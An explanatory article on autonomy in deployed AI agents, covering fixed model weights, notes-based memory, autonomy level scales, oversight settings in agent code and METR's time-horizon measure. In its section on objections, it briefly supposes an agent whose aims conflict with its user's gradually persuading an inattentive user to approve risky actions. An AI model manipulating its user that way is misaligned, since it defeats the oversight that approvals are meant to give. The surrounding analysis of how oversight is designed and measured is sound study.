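# Degrees of autonomy and open-ended learning in deployed AI systems

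## What an AI system is made of and what can change after release

An AI system's autonomy is the degree to which it acts, learns and chooses without a person directing it. Open-ended learning keeps producing things that are new and that an observer can still learn from. AI researchers have long studied both, but they became practical topics in the 2020s, when companies began to sell systems that write and run code, search the web and send messages for users.

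A deployed system consists of a model that a developer has released for use and the software, tools and stored data it runs with. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the same distinction, describing the model as the engine and the system as the finished application around it. Some of these parts stay the same for months and others change every few seconds, so whether "the AI" learns from use depends on which part one means.

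### The model and its training

In most of these systems the model is a large language model, a program that computes which piece of text is likely to come next. The pieces, called tokens, are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes the model as a mathematical function that takes any finite sequence of tokens and gives a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the function again, until the answer is complete. The numbers inside the function are called its parameters, or weights.

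Training is the process that sets θ. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates it with an unfinished sentence, "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." Early in training the model's completions are largely random. The training software compares the model's probabilities with the word that really came next, adjusts the parameters slightly, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. What the adjustments reduce is the prediction loss, which measures how badly the model predicted. For a text of T tokens x₁, x₂, …, the usual formula is

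L(θ) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If the next word was "right", a model that gave it a probability of 1 percent has a loss of about 4.6 on that word, and a model that gave it 50 percent has a loss of about 0.7. Over ordinary text the loss never reaches zero, because the earlier words don't fully determine the next one. In this example, "around" and "back" would also have been reasonable endings.

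Developers usually go on to reinforcement learning. The model now produces whole answers or whole series of actions, which are scored, and training adjusts θ to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores can come from human judgements or from an automatic check, such as whether a computer program passes its tests. Training with automatic checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), much of today's agents' ability to plan over several steps and use tools comes from techniques of this kind. Having been trained with reinforcement learning does not mean that a model keeps learning once people use it, because the scoring and adjusting happen on the developer's machines, normally before release.

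### From a model to an agent

On its own, a model takes in text, called its context, and returns text. It keeps nothing from one request to the next. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can handle in one run, counting both input and output. A chatbot seems to remember the start of a conversation because the surrounding software resends the whole conversation with each new message. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this for Codex, OpenAI's software agent, where each new input starts with the previous one and so grows with every exchange.

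An agent is an AI system with tools that let it act. Liu gives the common short definition, agent = model + harness, where the harness is the software around the model. The model requests an action through a tool call, which is a piece of output in a set format, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. Bolin calls this cycle the agent loop. It repeats until the model writes an ordinary message to the user instead of another tool call. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, and Bolin notes that a single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. Their results can overfill the context window, so Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter substitute once it passes a set length, which engineers call compaction.

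The harness does a good deal more than pass messages. In the account given in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), it determines what the model sees, which tools it can call, where the system stores its data, how it recovers from failures and when it may stop. Some of these settings bear directly on autonomy. Codex, for instance, puts into the context a list of the folders where the agent may write, and instructions on when to ask the user before running a command. An engineer who loosens those rules gets a more independent agent from exactly the same model. (Terms vary here. *SIA* (2026) treats "scaffold" and "harness" as synonyms, while *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists them as separate components.)

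Writers also disagree about whether the definition of an agent should include independence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines an agent as working "with little to no human oversight", while *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* requires only the loop. The looser definition is better for studying autonomy. It includes a coding agent whose owner approves every command, so researchers can measure the amount of oversight instead of assuming it from the definition.

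The last part is persistent state, which is whatever an agent keeps outside its parameters from one session to the next, such as notes and saved procedures. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, starts every session with an empty context window. Two kinds of text file carry knowledge between sessions: instructions that the user writes and notes that the agent writes for itself. The notes are stored on the user's computer, where the user can open, correct or delete them.

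### Why the released model stays fixed

Developers typically set a model's parameters before release and don't change them while people use it. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual model as "trained and deployed as a static artifact". Praise or correction in a chat has no effect on the parameters, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains for lay readers. When a chatbot recalls something about its user, the software has retrieved it from a separate database.

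Use of a model can indirectly affect the parameters of later models. OpenAI lists information from its users as one of the three main sources for developing its models, and lets users opt out. A conversation held today can therefore influence a model released next year, but only if the company selects it and trains on it. The model that took part in the conversation stays as it was.

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) lists three drawbacks of letting a model update its own parameters during use: the training infrastructure it requires, a new round of evaluation and safety tests after every update, and the risk of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material destroys abilities the model already had. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem work for a company that sells memory software for agents, so they have a commercial interest in making parameter updates look difficult,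 but researchers without such an interest describe the same obstacles.

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) puts a different problem first, the loss of certification. A released model accumulates a benchmark report, a review by people who tried to make it misbehave, tests of the products built on it and, increasingly, an outside sign-off. All of these apply to one exact set of weights, so if the weights change, the documents no longer describe the model in use. Transformer adds the danger of manipulation. If each user's feedback altered the weights, hostile users could easily teach the model to be racist, and enough updates from well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training.

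A developer can revise or replace a fixed model at any time. In February 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant, a model already in use, to give its answers a more measured tone, and kept the name. If a model behaves differently from last week, the company may have changed it, so the difference alone doesn't show that the model learned from its users.

### What can still change around it

Even with θ fixed, two identical questions can get different answers, because the software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Changing the context has a larger effect. A model given a manual that was not in its training data can answer questions about it, a capacity known as in-context learning. The effect lasts as long as the manual stays in the context.

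The persistent state changes more slowly, as notes accumulate over weeks, and so does the harness, which its developer can extend with new tools or instructions. Both can outlast the model. OpenAI tells users in *What to expect when models change* that their earlier conversations and the background they have shared about themselves can carry over to a replacement model. The stored material then stays the same while θ changes, which is the reverse of the usual situation.

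The agent's surroundings also change, which is easy to mistake for learning. After a coding agent repairs a faulty program, the next job on that program may go more smoothly even though the agent is no better at its work. *Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents improve with experience, separates changes in the environment from changes in the agent. It counts a record in an application as part of the environment and a summary that the harness brings into the model's context as part of the agent.

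### A rule for what changes

The same paper has a compact formula for everything that can count as learning in such a system:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the parameters and s the persistent state. The letter e stands for experience, meaning the data and signals available to learn from: records of tool calls and their results, training examples, scores, corrections. U is the update, whatever procedure turns the old pair (θ, s) into the new one. It could be a training run on thousands of chips or a few lines of code that save a note. The subscript n counts updates, so one update may draw on a single event or on a month of them. For a fixed model the rule becomes

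Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ) = (θₙ, sₙ₊₁)

with the same θ on both sides.

A coding agent starts on a new project with no notes, so s₀ is empty. It runs the project's tests, which fail because they need Redis, a small database program, running on the same computer. Nothing in the project's files mentions this. The agent reads the error message, starts Redis and runs the tests again, and they pass. So far the agent has only used its context, and if the session ended now, the next one would begin with the same failure. The agent then saves a note that the tests need a local Redis. The experience e₀ is the failed command, the error message and the successful second run. The new state s₁ contains one note, and the parameters are unchanged, θ₁ = θ₀. In the next session, the harness loads the note into an empty context, so the agent can start Redis before it runs the tests.

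Anthropic uses this note as an example of something a user can ask Claude Code to remember. Unless asked, Claude Code doesn't save what it could work out again from the code, including debugging fixes. That is why it matters in the story that the project's files didn't contain the information.

The same failure could have changed θ instead. Dong and colleagues built a system that collects records of a model's work on the user's side and extracts lessons from them as text. It then trains the model on the developer's side until the model, without the lessons, produces outputs similar to those of a copy that has the lessons in its context. The user then receives the retrained model with its new parameters. This is one of several ways a released system can learn.

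Sources disagree on whether saving a note counts as learning. Transformer reserves the word for changes to the weights, and compares a note-keeping chatbot to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos reminders on his skin. Zhao and colleagues also count changes to s, if they improve later work while keeping earlier abilities. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires the change to persist, so a system that spends an hour of extra computation on one question and is unchanged afterwards has not learned. The disagreement is largely about the word, since all of them would describe the Redis case as a change in s with θ left alone.

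A note, unlike a change to θ, can act only through the context window. At the start of a session, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its notes index, whichever is less, and it opens the more detailed files only when it needs them. Even a loaded note may have no effect; Anthropic describes such notes as context, not enforced settings. A change to θ needs no loading and can alter the answer to any question, including questions nobody had in mind when making it. It is also harder to undo, because a user can find and delete a wrong note in a minute, but nobody can do that with a wrong adjustment spread over billions of parameters.

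### Three questions that people run together

When people call an AI system autonomous, they may mean that it works for a long time without help, that it learns from what happens to it, or that it chooses its own goals. The update rule describes only how the system learns, not how long it works without help or where its tasks come from.

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to make a slow program faster, switches off its note-keeping and goes home. The agent works alone for ten hours and runs several hundred commands. It is highly independent if judged by how long it acted alone. It is not independent at all if judged by whether it learned, because neither θ nor s changed and the next session will start exactly where this one did. It is partly independent if judged by who chose the goal, because the engineer set the goal but the agent picked which parts of the program to rewrite and in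 what order.

Zhao and colleagues separate some of this using a five-tier scale. At the bottom tier, fixed rules determine what an agent keeps from its experience. One tier up, the agent makes those choices itself, but people still supply the goals. The agent also chooses which research problems to pursue only at the top tier. Because each tier requires everything below it, the scale cannot classify a system that picks its own problems but remembers none of them. It also does not consider how many hours a system can work unaided.

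## What autonomy means for an AI system

The word "autonomous" had several meanings in robotics and philosophy before anyone applied it to language models, and people writing about agents still use all of them.

### Four senses of the word

In engineering, autonomy usually means acting without a person's approval. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) calls this decision autonomy and defines it as an AI system's ability to implement decisions without human oversight. The EU AI Act, quoted in the paper, similarly refers to systems with "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement".

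A stricter sense of autonomy requires the system to choose the means. *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* treats action without intervention as mere automation, and counts a system as autonomous only if it can generate possible courses of action and choose one. A drone that is given a destination and plans its own route would qualify. The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi calls this executive autonomy.

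In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995), Castelfranchi distinguishes autonomy in how a system pursues a goal from motivational autonomy, which means having goals of one's own. In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), Wolfhart Totschnig calls the engineers' notion of autonomy "oddly weak" because it requires only that a system pursue a fixed goal without guidance. Philosophers, by contrast, usually mean that an autonomous being decides for itself what its goal or principle of action will be.

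The fourth sense comes from *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter in a widely used AI textbook. Russell and Norvig (1995) call a system autonomous to the extent that its own experience, rather than knowledge built in by its designer, determines its behaviour. They imagine a clock whose owner flies from California to Australia. If the manufacturer had foreseen the trip and built in a time change for the right day, the clock would show the correct time, but the intelligence would seem to belong to the manufacturer. Their other example is the dung beetle, which plugs its nest with a ball of dung. If someone takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle carries on and goes through the motions of plugging the nest without it. A later edition of the chapter describes the opposite case, a vacuum cleaner that learns to foresee where and when dirt will appear.

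Russell and Norvig acknowledge in a footnote that "autonomous" has also come to mean free of immediate human control, and call their own sense stronger. But the two requirements are different, since a system could learn a great deal and still need a person's approval for every action.

Three simple cases separate the four senses.

| System | Acts without approval | Chooses the means | Chooses the ends | Relies on its own experience |
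|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No | No |
| Script that runs for a year | Yes | No | No | No |
| Agent that works ten hours on a fully specified job | Yes, once started | Partly | No | Partly |

A thermostat switches the heating on below 20 degrees and off above it, without anyone approving each switch. Russell and Norvig's discussion of lookup tables suggests that responding to what it senses in this way doesn't amount to relying on its own experience. An agent with a stored action for every possible history of observations would react to everything around it, but they give it no autonomy because the designer has done all the calculation in advance. A thermostat is a very small lookup table of this kind, but one that learned how slowly a particular house warms up, and started the heating earlier, would have a little autonomy in their sense.

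The script copies a database to a second computer every night. After a year, it has run unattended almost 900 times as long as the agent, but it is no more autonomous in the other three senses than on the first night. If someone renames the database, the script fails for the same reason as the dung beetle. The length of time a system runs alone is therefore little guide to its autonomy unless one also knows what it had to decide in that time.

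Suppose an engineer asks the agent to translate a program of 300 files into another programming language, keep every function's name and make the existing tests pass. The specification fixes the goal and the test of success, but not the order of the files or what to do about a feature that the new language lacks, so the agent chooses some of the means. If the engineer also dictated every command, the agent would have no such choices and would do only what a script could do.

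The last entry in the agent's row is debatable. The agent relies on experience when it reads error messages and changes its approach, but most of its skill comes from training before release. Nobody wrote that knowledge by hand, so it is hard to call it the designer's. However, the agent had it before the job began, and like any built-in assumption, it can fail when the job differs from the training data. In a deployed system with fixed parameters, it works much like the beetle's instincts.

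Much of the confusion goes away once a speaker says what the system is independent of, and in which decisions. Castelfranchi treats autonomy as a relation in which X is autonomous from Y, in a given context, with respect to a given goal (slides, 2011). The translating agent is autonomous from the engineer in choosing the order of the files, but not in choosing the language. It also isn't autonomous from the company that runs the model and can cut off access.

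### From undersea robots to AI agents

Engineers have long tried to number the degrees of a machine's independence. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised in 1978 for the remote control of undersea vehicles. A single scale gives only one number to a machine, even if it gathers data entirely by itself but leaves every decision to its operator. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) addresses this by splitting the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying the action out. Each function has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system gets a profile of four levels.

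The best-known scale of autonomy comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. It gives each driving system a single level from 0 to 5, based on which parts of the driving the system does, where it can operate and who takes over when something goes wrong. At level 3 the car drives itself, but a human must be ready to take over. At level 4 the system can handle failures without a human, and at level 5 it can do so in any environment.

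Writers on AI have borrowed the idea of levels but disagree about what the levels should measure. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares three proposals. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel define levels by how much of a task the agent can perform. Meredith Ringel Morris and co-authors define them by the AI's role. For example, an AI in the role of consultant does substantial work, but only when a person calls on it. They expect higher levels to become available as capability grows. The third proposal defines levels by the user's role.

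*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil, criticises scales modelled on driving because they often merge what a system can do with what it is allowed to do. The two are fairly close in a car, because the task is always driving and the main reason to withhold control is that the system might drive badly. But a company may have other reasons to restrict a competent coding agent, such as concerns about who would be accountable for a mistake or whether anyone could reverse it.

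### Five levels defined by the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which it is designed to work without its user's involvement. The user is whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI agent. The paper separates autonomy from capability, meaning how well the agent performs on benchmarks, and from agency, which in practice depends largely on the agent's tools. For example, an agent that can only use a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background has low agency and high autonomy, while one that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has high agency and low autonomy.

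In the illustration, the model, tools, computer and request are the same at every level. The user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

| Level | User's role | What the user can do | What the agent does with the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Plan the work, call on the agent when needed, approve any action it suggests | Suggests search terms, summarises reports the user is reading, completes code |
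| L2 | Collaborator | Edit the plan, divide up the tasks, change the agent's work directly, take over at any point | Reads and summarises reports while the user analyses data |
| L3 | Consultant | Give preferences and feedback, pause the agent, request changes | Plans and does most of the research, asks which literature to explore further |
| L4 | Approver | Set conditions for approval in advance, supply passwords, accept or reject consequential actions | Chooses the data and the report's format, asks the user to confirm the format |
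| L5 | Observer | Read the activity logs, use an emergency off switch | Produces the whole report without asking anything |

The user loses direct control between L2 and L3. If an agent is writing a report, a user at L2 (a collaborator) can rewrite a paragraph directly, while a user at L3 (a consultant) has to ask the agent to rewrite it. Between L3 and L4, the agent starts to make the proposals. An L3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report, while an L4 agent proposes a casual document with bullet points and asks the user to approve or reject it.

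At L5, the user cannot give any input after making the request, which is a stricter condition than everyday talk of "fully autonomous" agents suggests. Feng and colleagues think the risks of L5 agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They think these agents might be justified in a sealed environment, or when the material is so complex that a user's intervention would make the result worse.

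Real products rarely fit on one level. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the scale to 30 widely used agents and mostly assigned ranges. Browser agents, which click and type on web pages, were at L4 to L5. Business platforms were lower while a person was setting up a workflow, and often rose to L3 to L5 once an event such as a new email could start the agent. Within a single chat product, ordinary conversation was at L1 and a "deep research" function at L3 to L5. Feng and colleagues had put one such function, Google's Gemini Deep Research, at L3. A three-level range for one function suggests that the boundaries are hard to apply, even for a team that included the scale's first author. The team worked from public documents and demonstrations and ran no experiments on the agents' behaviour, so its levels describe what the products allow.

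Changing one setting can move an agent across most of the scale. Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to replace an outdated software library throughout a program, which requires editing 40 files and running the tests several times. With the harness set to ask before every action, the agent proposes each edit and waits for the engineer to accept it, which is a mark of L1. The engineer then restarts the job with the same model, tools and request, but sets the harness to ask only before the agent publishes the changes to the version that colleagues use. The agent now edits all 40 files, runs the tests, fixes what fails and stops only once, which is L4.

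The L1 label fits the first run imperfectly, because Feng and colleagues' operator also does the high-level planning, whereas in that run the agent decided which files to change and how. Their levels combine who plans, who approves and who can take over, but an approval setting changes only who approves. The older approach of Parasuraman and colleagues describes the example more exactly. In both runs, the agent gathered information, analysed it and carried out the edits automatically. Only the selection of actions changed, from shared to almost fully automatic.

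### Scoring autonomy from an agent's code

If settings in the harness determine so much of an agent's autonomy, an inspector might be able to assess it by reading the code without running the agent. Cihon and colleagues tried this on applications built with AutoGen, an open-source agent framework. They examined the orchestration code, the part of the harness that passes outputs between models, tools and people.

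The scheme covers two attributes, impact and oversight. Impact is what the system could do, which depends on the actions open to it and the environment it runs in. Oversight is how far people can monitor and direct the system, which depends on how the agents' interactions are organised, whether a human is in the loop and whether anyone can see what is happening. Each of these five items gets a lower, middle or higher autonomy score, based mostly on settings in the code. The setting for the human in the loop is `human_input_mode`. At ALWAYS, the agent asks for human input after every step. At TERMINATE, it consults the user only about when to stop, and at NEVER it does not wait for a person. Another setting, `use_docker`, shows whether the code runs inside a container that prevents it from directly altering the host computer. A third limits the number of rounds the agents may exchange, and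 an application that leaves it unset gets the higher score.

Three researchers scored ten applications and then agreed on consensus scores. Eight of the ten could run arbitrary code. Seven had access to both the internet and the machine they ran on, and seven got the higher score for never consulting the user. All ten had logs. Developers mostly kept AutoGen's default settings, with exceptions such as Composio, which consistently switched off the protective container. Framework designers therefore have a lot of influence over how much oversight the applications built on their frameworks have.

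The raters' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.64 overall, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.65 for the human in the loop but only 0.30 for actions, because developers can add custom tools that don't appear in the standard settings. Some consensus scores are also hard to interpret. Dream Team and GraphRAG_Ollama each have one sub-agent that involves a person and others that do not, yet they received opposite scores for the human in the loop. The study covers only ten applications and one framework, so it shows that the method is workable but provides little evidence about agents in general.

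Code inspection also has limits that a larger sample would not remove. The code can show that an agent asks for approval, but it is hard to rank a request after every mouse click against one after several failed searches without knowing what is at stake in each. A sub-agent that talks to the user can make a system look supervised while other sub-agents do the work unseen. The code also doesn't show how the system behaves in unfamiliar situations, or whether users understand what they are approving. Outsiders often cannot read the code at all. Staufer and colleagues found that 23 of the 30 agents they studied were fully closed-source products.

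Feng and colleagues propose determining an agent's level by observing it at work, in what they call an assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks without a user. If its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, it counts as L5. If not, a standby user offers help typical of L4, such as approvals, then help typical of L3, and so on until the agent succeeds. The agent's level is the one that matches the help it received in the successful round.

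This procedure would capture the interaction that code inspection misses, but it doesn't measure autonomy as they define it. An agent may fail the first round because it can't do the tasks, or because its harness makes it wait for an approval that never comes. The procedure lowers the agent's autonomy level in both cases, although only the second reflects how much involvement the designers built in.

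### The argument that autonomy is a design choice

Feng and colleagues mainly argue that developers need not treat autonomy as an automatic result of improving models.

1. An agent's autonomy is the extent to which its design lets it operate without the user's involvement.
2. That involvement depends on the controls around the model, such as when the agent must stop and whether the user can edit its work.
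3. A developer can change those controls and keep the model, the tools and the environment the same.
4. Changing the controls does not change what the model and its tools are capable of.
5. So one level of capability is compatible with several levels of autonomy, and the developer chooses among them.

The argument relies heavily on its first premise, which is a definition. Anyone who uses "autonomy" to mean skill at finishing long tasks without help will reject it, and *Defining AI Agents* notes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. The definition is useful in practice because it gives us separate words for ability and permission. Organisations routinely restrict people who are able to do a job, as when an experienced employee needs a signature before spending money.

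The third premise can be tested against evidence, and ExxonMobil's framework includes two examples. Zheng and colleagues rate each system on two five-level scales, one for capability and one for what the company allows it to do. One system finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. They judged it capable of the fourth level, which means carrying out an open-ended task given only a goal. The company runs it at the third level, with a human supervisor, because a bad repair could corrupt data that other systems use. The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision, but the company only lets it give advice because engineers can't undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is installed in a well.

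The company's own staff made these ratings and picked the two systems as illustrations. The ratings are still enough to support the third premise, which requires only that permission can change while capability stays the same. Finding the right way to change permission is a separate engineering problem. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) accepts that autonomy and agency are independent, but says that nobody has given a systematic account of the techniques for adjusting either.

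The fourth premise holds for the model and its tools, but not for measured results. An agent that can ask an expert questions may finish tasks it would fail alone. A benchmark score therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports how much help the agent had.

### Objections and replies

Some levels of autonomy seem to require a minimum capability, regardless of how a developer configures the system. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents that could send email, run commands and manage files, places them at L2 on Mirsky's six-level scale (2025). An L3 agent on that scale must recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand over to a person. The agents in the study couldn't do so reliably, and a developer can't add that judgement by changing an approval setting. Similarly, on Feng and colleagues' scale, an L3 agent must consult the user at useful moments, and an L4 agent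 must recognise which actions are consequential.

Zheng and colleagues reply that autonomy is still a design choice, but capability sets an upper limit and the organisation chooses a level below it. Their version of the limit is too simple. They pair the lowest capability level with the lowest permission level, at which a system does nothing until a person calls on it. A thermostat has hardly any capability, yet it acts safely for years without anyone calling on it. Elsewhere they say that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tightly constrained scope, which fits the thermostat better. How much capability a given level of autonomy requires depends on the task.

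Fixed rules can also replace some of the missing judgement. For example, a user of an L4 agent can specify in advance that it must stop at every login screen, and ordinary software can detect most of those screens. But such rules cover only the situations that someone foresaw. The objection is much weaker at L5, because an agent that never consults the user doesn't need to judge when to do so. A developer can run an incompetent agent at L5, and it would still be autonomous under the definition.

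Another objection is that the designer's choice may not last. Users who approve every request without reading it turn an L4 agent into something close to L5. Feng and colleagues recognise this danger but offer no solution. Defaults can also have exceptions. Staufer and colleagues report that HubSpot's Breeze, a platform for building business agents, requires approval by default, but that agents which start automatically can work in the background without it. Finally, *From Tool to Agent* (2026) points out that a worker who uses an AI system may have had no say in its level of autonomy.

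Developers, employers and users share the choice of how much autonomy a system has, so the argument that autonomy is separate from capability still holds if "whoever controls the settings" replaces "the developer". Feng and colleagues suggest autonomy certificates as a partial safeguard. An outside body would confirm that an agent operates at a stated level of autonomy and no higher, and the certificate would need renewal if the agent gained a new tool or moved to a new environment. A certificate could limit what an agent does without asking, but it couldn't ensure that people read the agent's requests.

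The agent can also shift the level, which is harder to address. At L3 and L4, when the agent stops to ask depends partly on the model's judgement, which comes from training. Two models in the same harness, with identical settings, could interrupt their users at very different rates. Feng and colleagues raise the worse possibility that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's might gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. In such cases the settings show only what the agent may do without asking, and records of real work are needed to find out how often it asks.

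## How long a task a model can complete alone

An agent may be unable to finish a task even when the user has switched off every approval request. The best-known measure of how long a task a model can complete is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced in March 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human.

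METR chose to measure tasks by the time a person needs to complete them because ordinary benchmarks don't show a long-term trend. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon reach the top score on a benchmark, and researchers replace it with a harder one whose scores they can't compare with the old ones. METR's original study used human time to put three sets of tasks on one scale, from fragments of a developer's work that take 1 to 30 seconds to research problems that can occupy an expert for eight hours.

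### How METR calculates it

METR starts by timing professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that takes one person two hours and another eight counts as a four-hour task. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

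Next, the model attempts the same tasks in a harness that gives it tools. METR picks and adjusts the harness using a small practice set, then runs the model six separate times on each task in a larger test set, for roughly a thousand runs in all. Software checks most of the results.

METR then fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and stays between 0 and 1. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes it, the curve predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. On this scale, the step from one hour to two is as large as the step from eight to sixteen. The curve can be written as

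p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b · log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the time a person needs, p(t) is the model's chance of success, h is the 50% horizon, and b is the slope, which sets how fast success falls with each doubling of task length. Fitting the curve means finding the h and b that best match the runs. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero, so the chance of success is one half. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success.

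Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.7. A 4-hour task is two doublings shorter than 16 hours, so the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^−1.4), or about 80%. The 80% horizon is therefore 4 hours. The same curve gives 94% on a 1-hour task and 20% on a 64-hour task. The chance of success reaches 99% only when the task is as short as about 10 minutes.

Real curves can be flatter than this. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a gap of more than three doublings.

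In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar and that a graph requiring only half the attempts to succeed does not address reliability at all. METR answers that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few faulty ones could distort the result. It expects the horizon at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. Even if the growth rates match, Marcus is still right that someone who needs dependable work can hand over only much shorter tasks than the headline figure suggests.

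A 50 percent success rate is also an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would therefore help with some failures but not others, and a user may not know in advance which kind of task they have.

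### The record since 2025

| METR published | Model | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 50 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours, after a correction |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | At least 16 hours |
| November 2026 | Best public models, on new tasks | Up to 27 hours |

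METR changed its tasks twice in this period. The first three figures come from the original collection. In January 2026, METR (2026) switched to a larger set of 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. Even this set was too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026. METR published the result with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The November update therefore needed harder tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended work. In METR's report on the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of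 about 3.6 months.

Growth has sped up since METR's first study, which found that task length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a later METR estimate of 129 days, or a little over four months, for the period after 2023. The table shows a similar pace, with five doublings, from 50 minutes to 27 hours, in the 20 months between the two publications. That comparison is approximate because the tasks changed, and METR found the trend somewhat sensitive to which tasks are included.

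### What the time horizon does not measure

The hours in a 16-hour horizon measure a task's difficulty by how long it would take a person, not how long the model works. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and need to look up less. A model also cannot reach a long horizon by doing many easy tasks. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. Its typical long task is more like repairing a complex system in which each fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier fixes.

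The horizon also doesn't measure how much freedom a model has in use. METR lets every agent act freely in a test environment until it finishes or reaches a limit, so a product's approval settings and the length of the turns its users allow don't affect the published figure.

A long horizon also doesn't show that a model has learned from its work. The six runs on each task are independent, so METR's procedure excludes by design any improvement an agent might make by keeping notes between runs. The horizons in the table rose because companies released new models and engineers built better harnesses around them. Marcus suspects that much of the recent gain came from added tools, such as programs that run and check code, more than from the models themselves. The published horizons can't be used to test this, because each one measures a model and its harness together.

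### How uncertain the figures are

Estimates for the strongest models have very wide error bars. For Claude Opus 4.6, *i underestimated ai capabilities again* gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, or from most of a day's work to more than a week's. The interval is so wide partly because the model solved most of METR's tasks. METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which requires plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that. When a model fails few tasks, small changes in the fit can move the estimate a long way. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, and correcting one mistake in the fitting procedure lowered it to about 12.

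The human times are uncertain too, especially for the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the other 26. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls the group of people METR timed exceedingly small and biased.

METR treated each human completion time as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis, let the times vary, which made the confidence intervals 14 percent wider. If the times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, because a task that some experts fail is harder than the successful times indicate.

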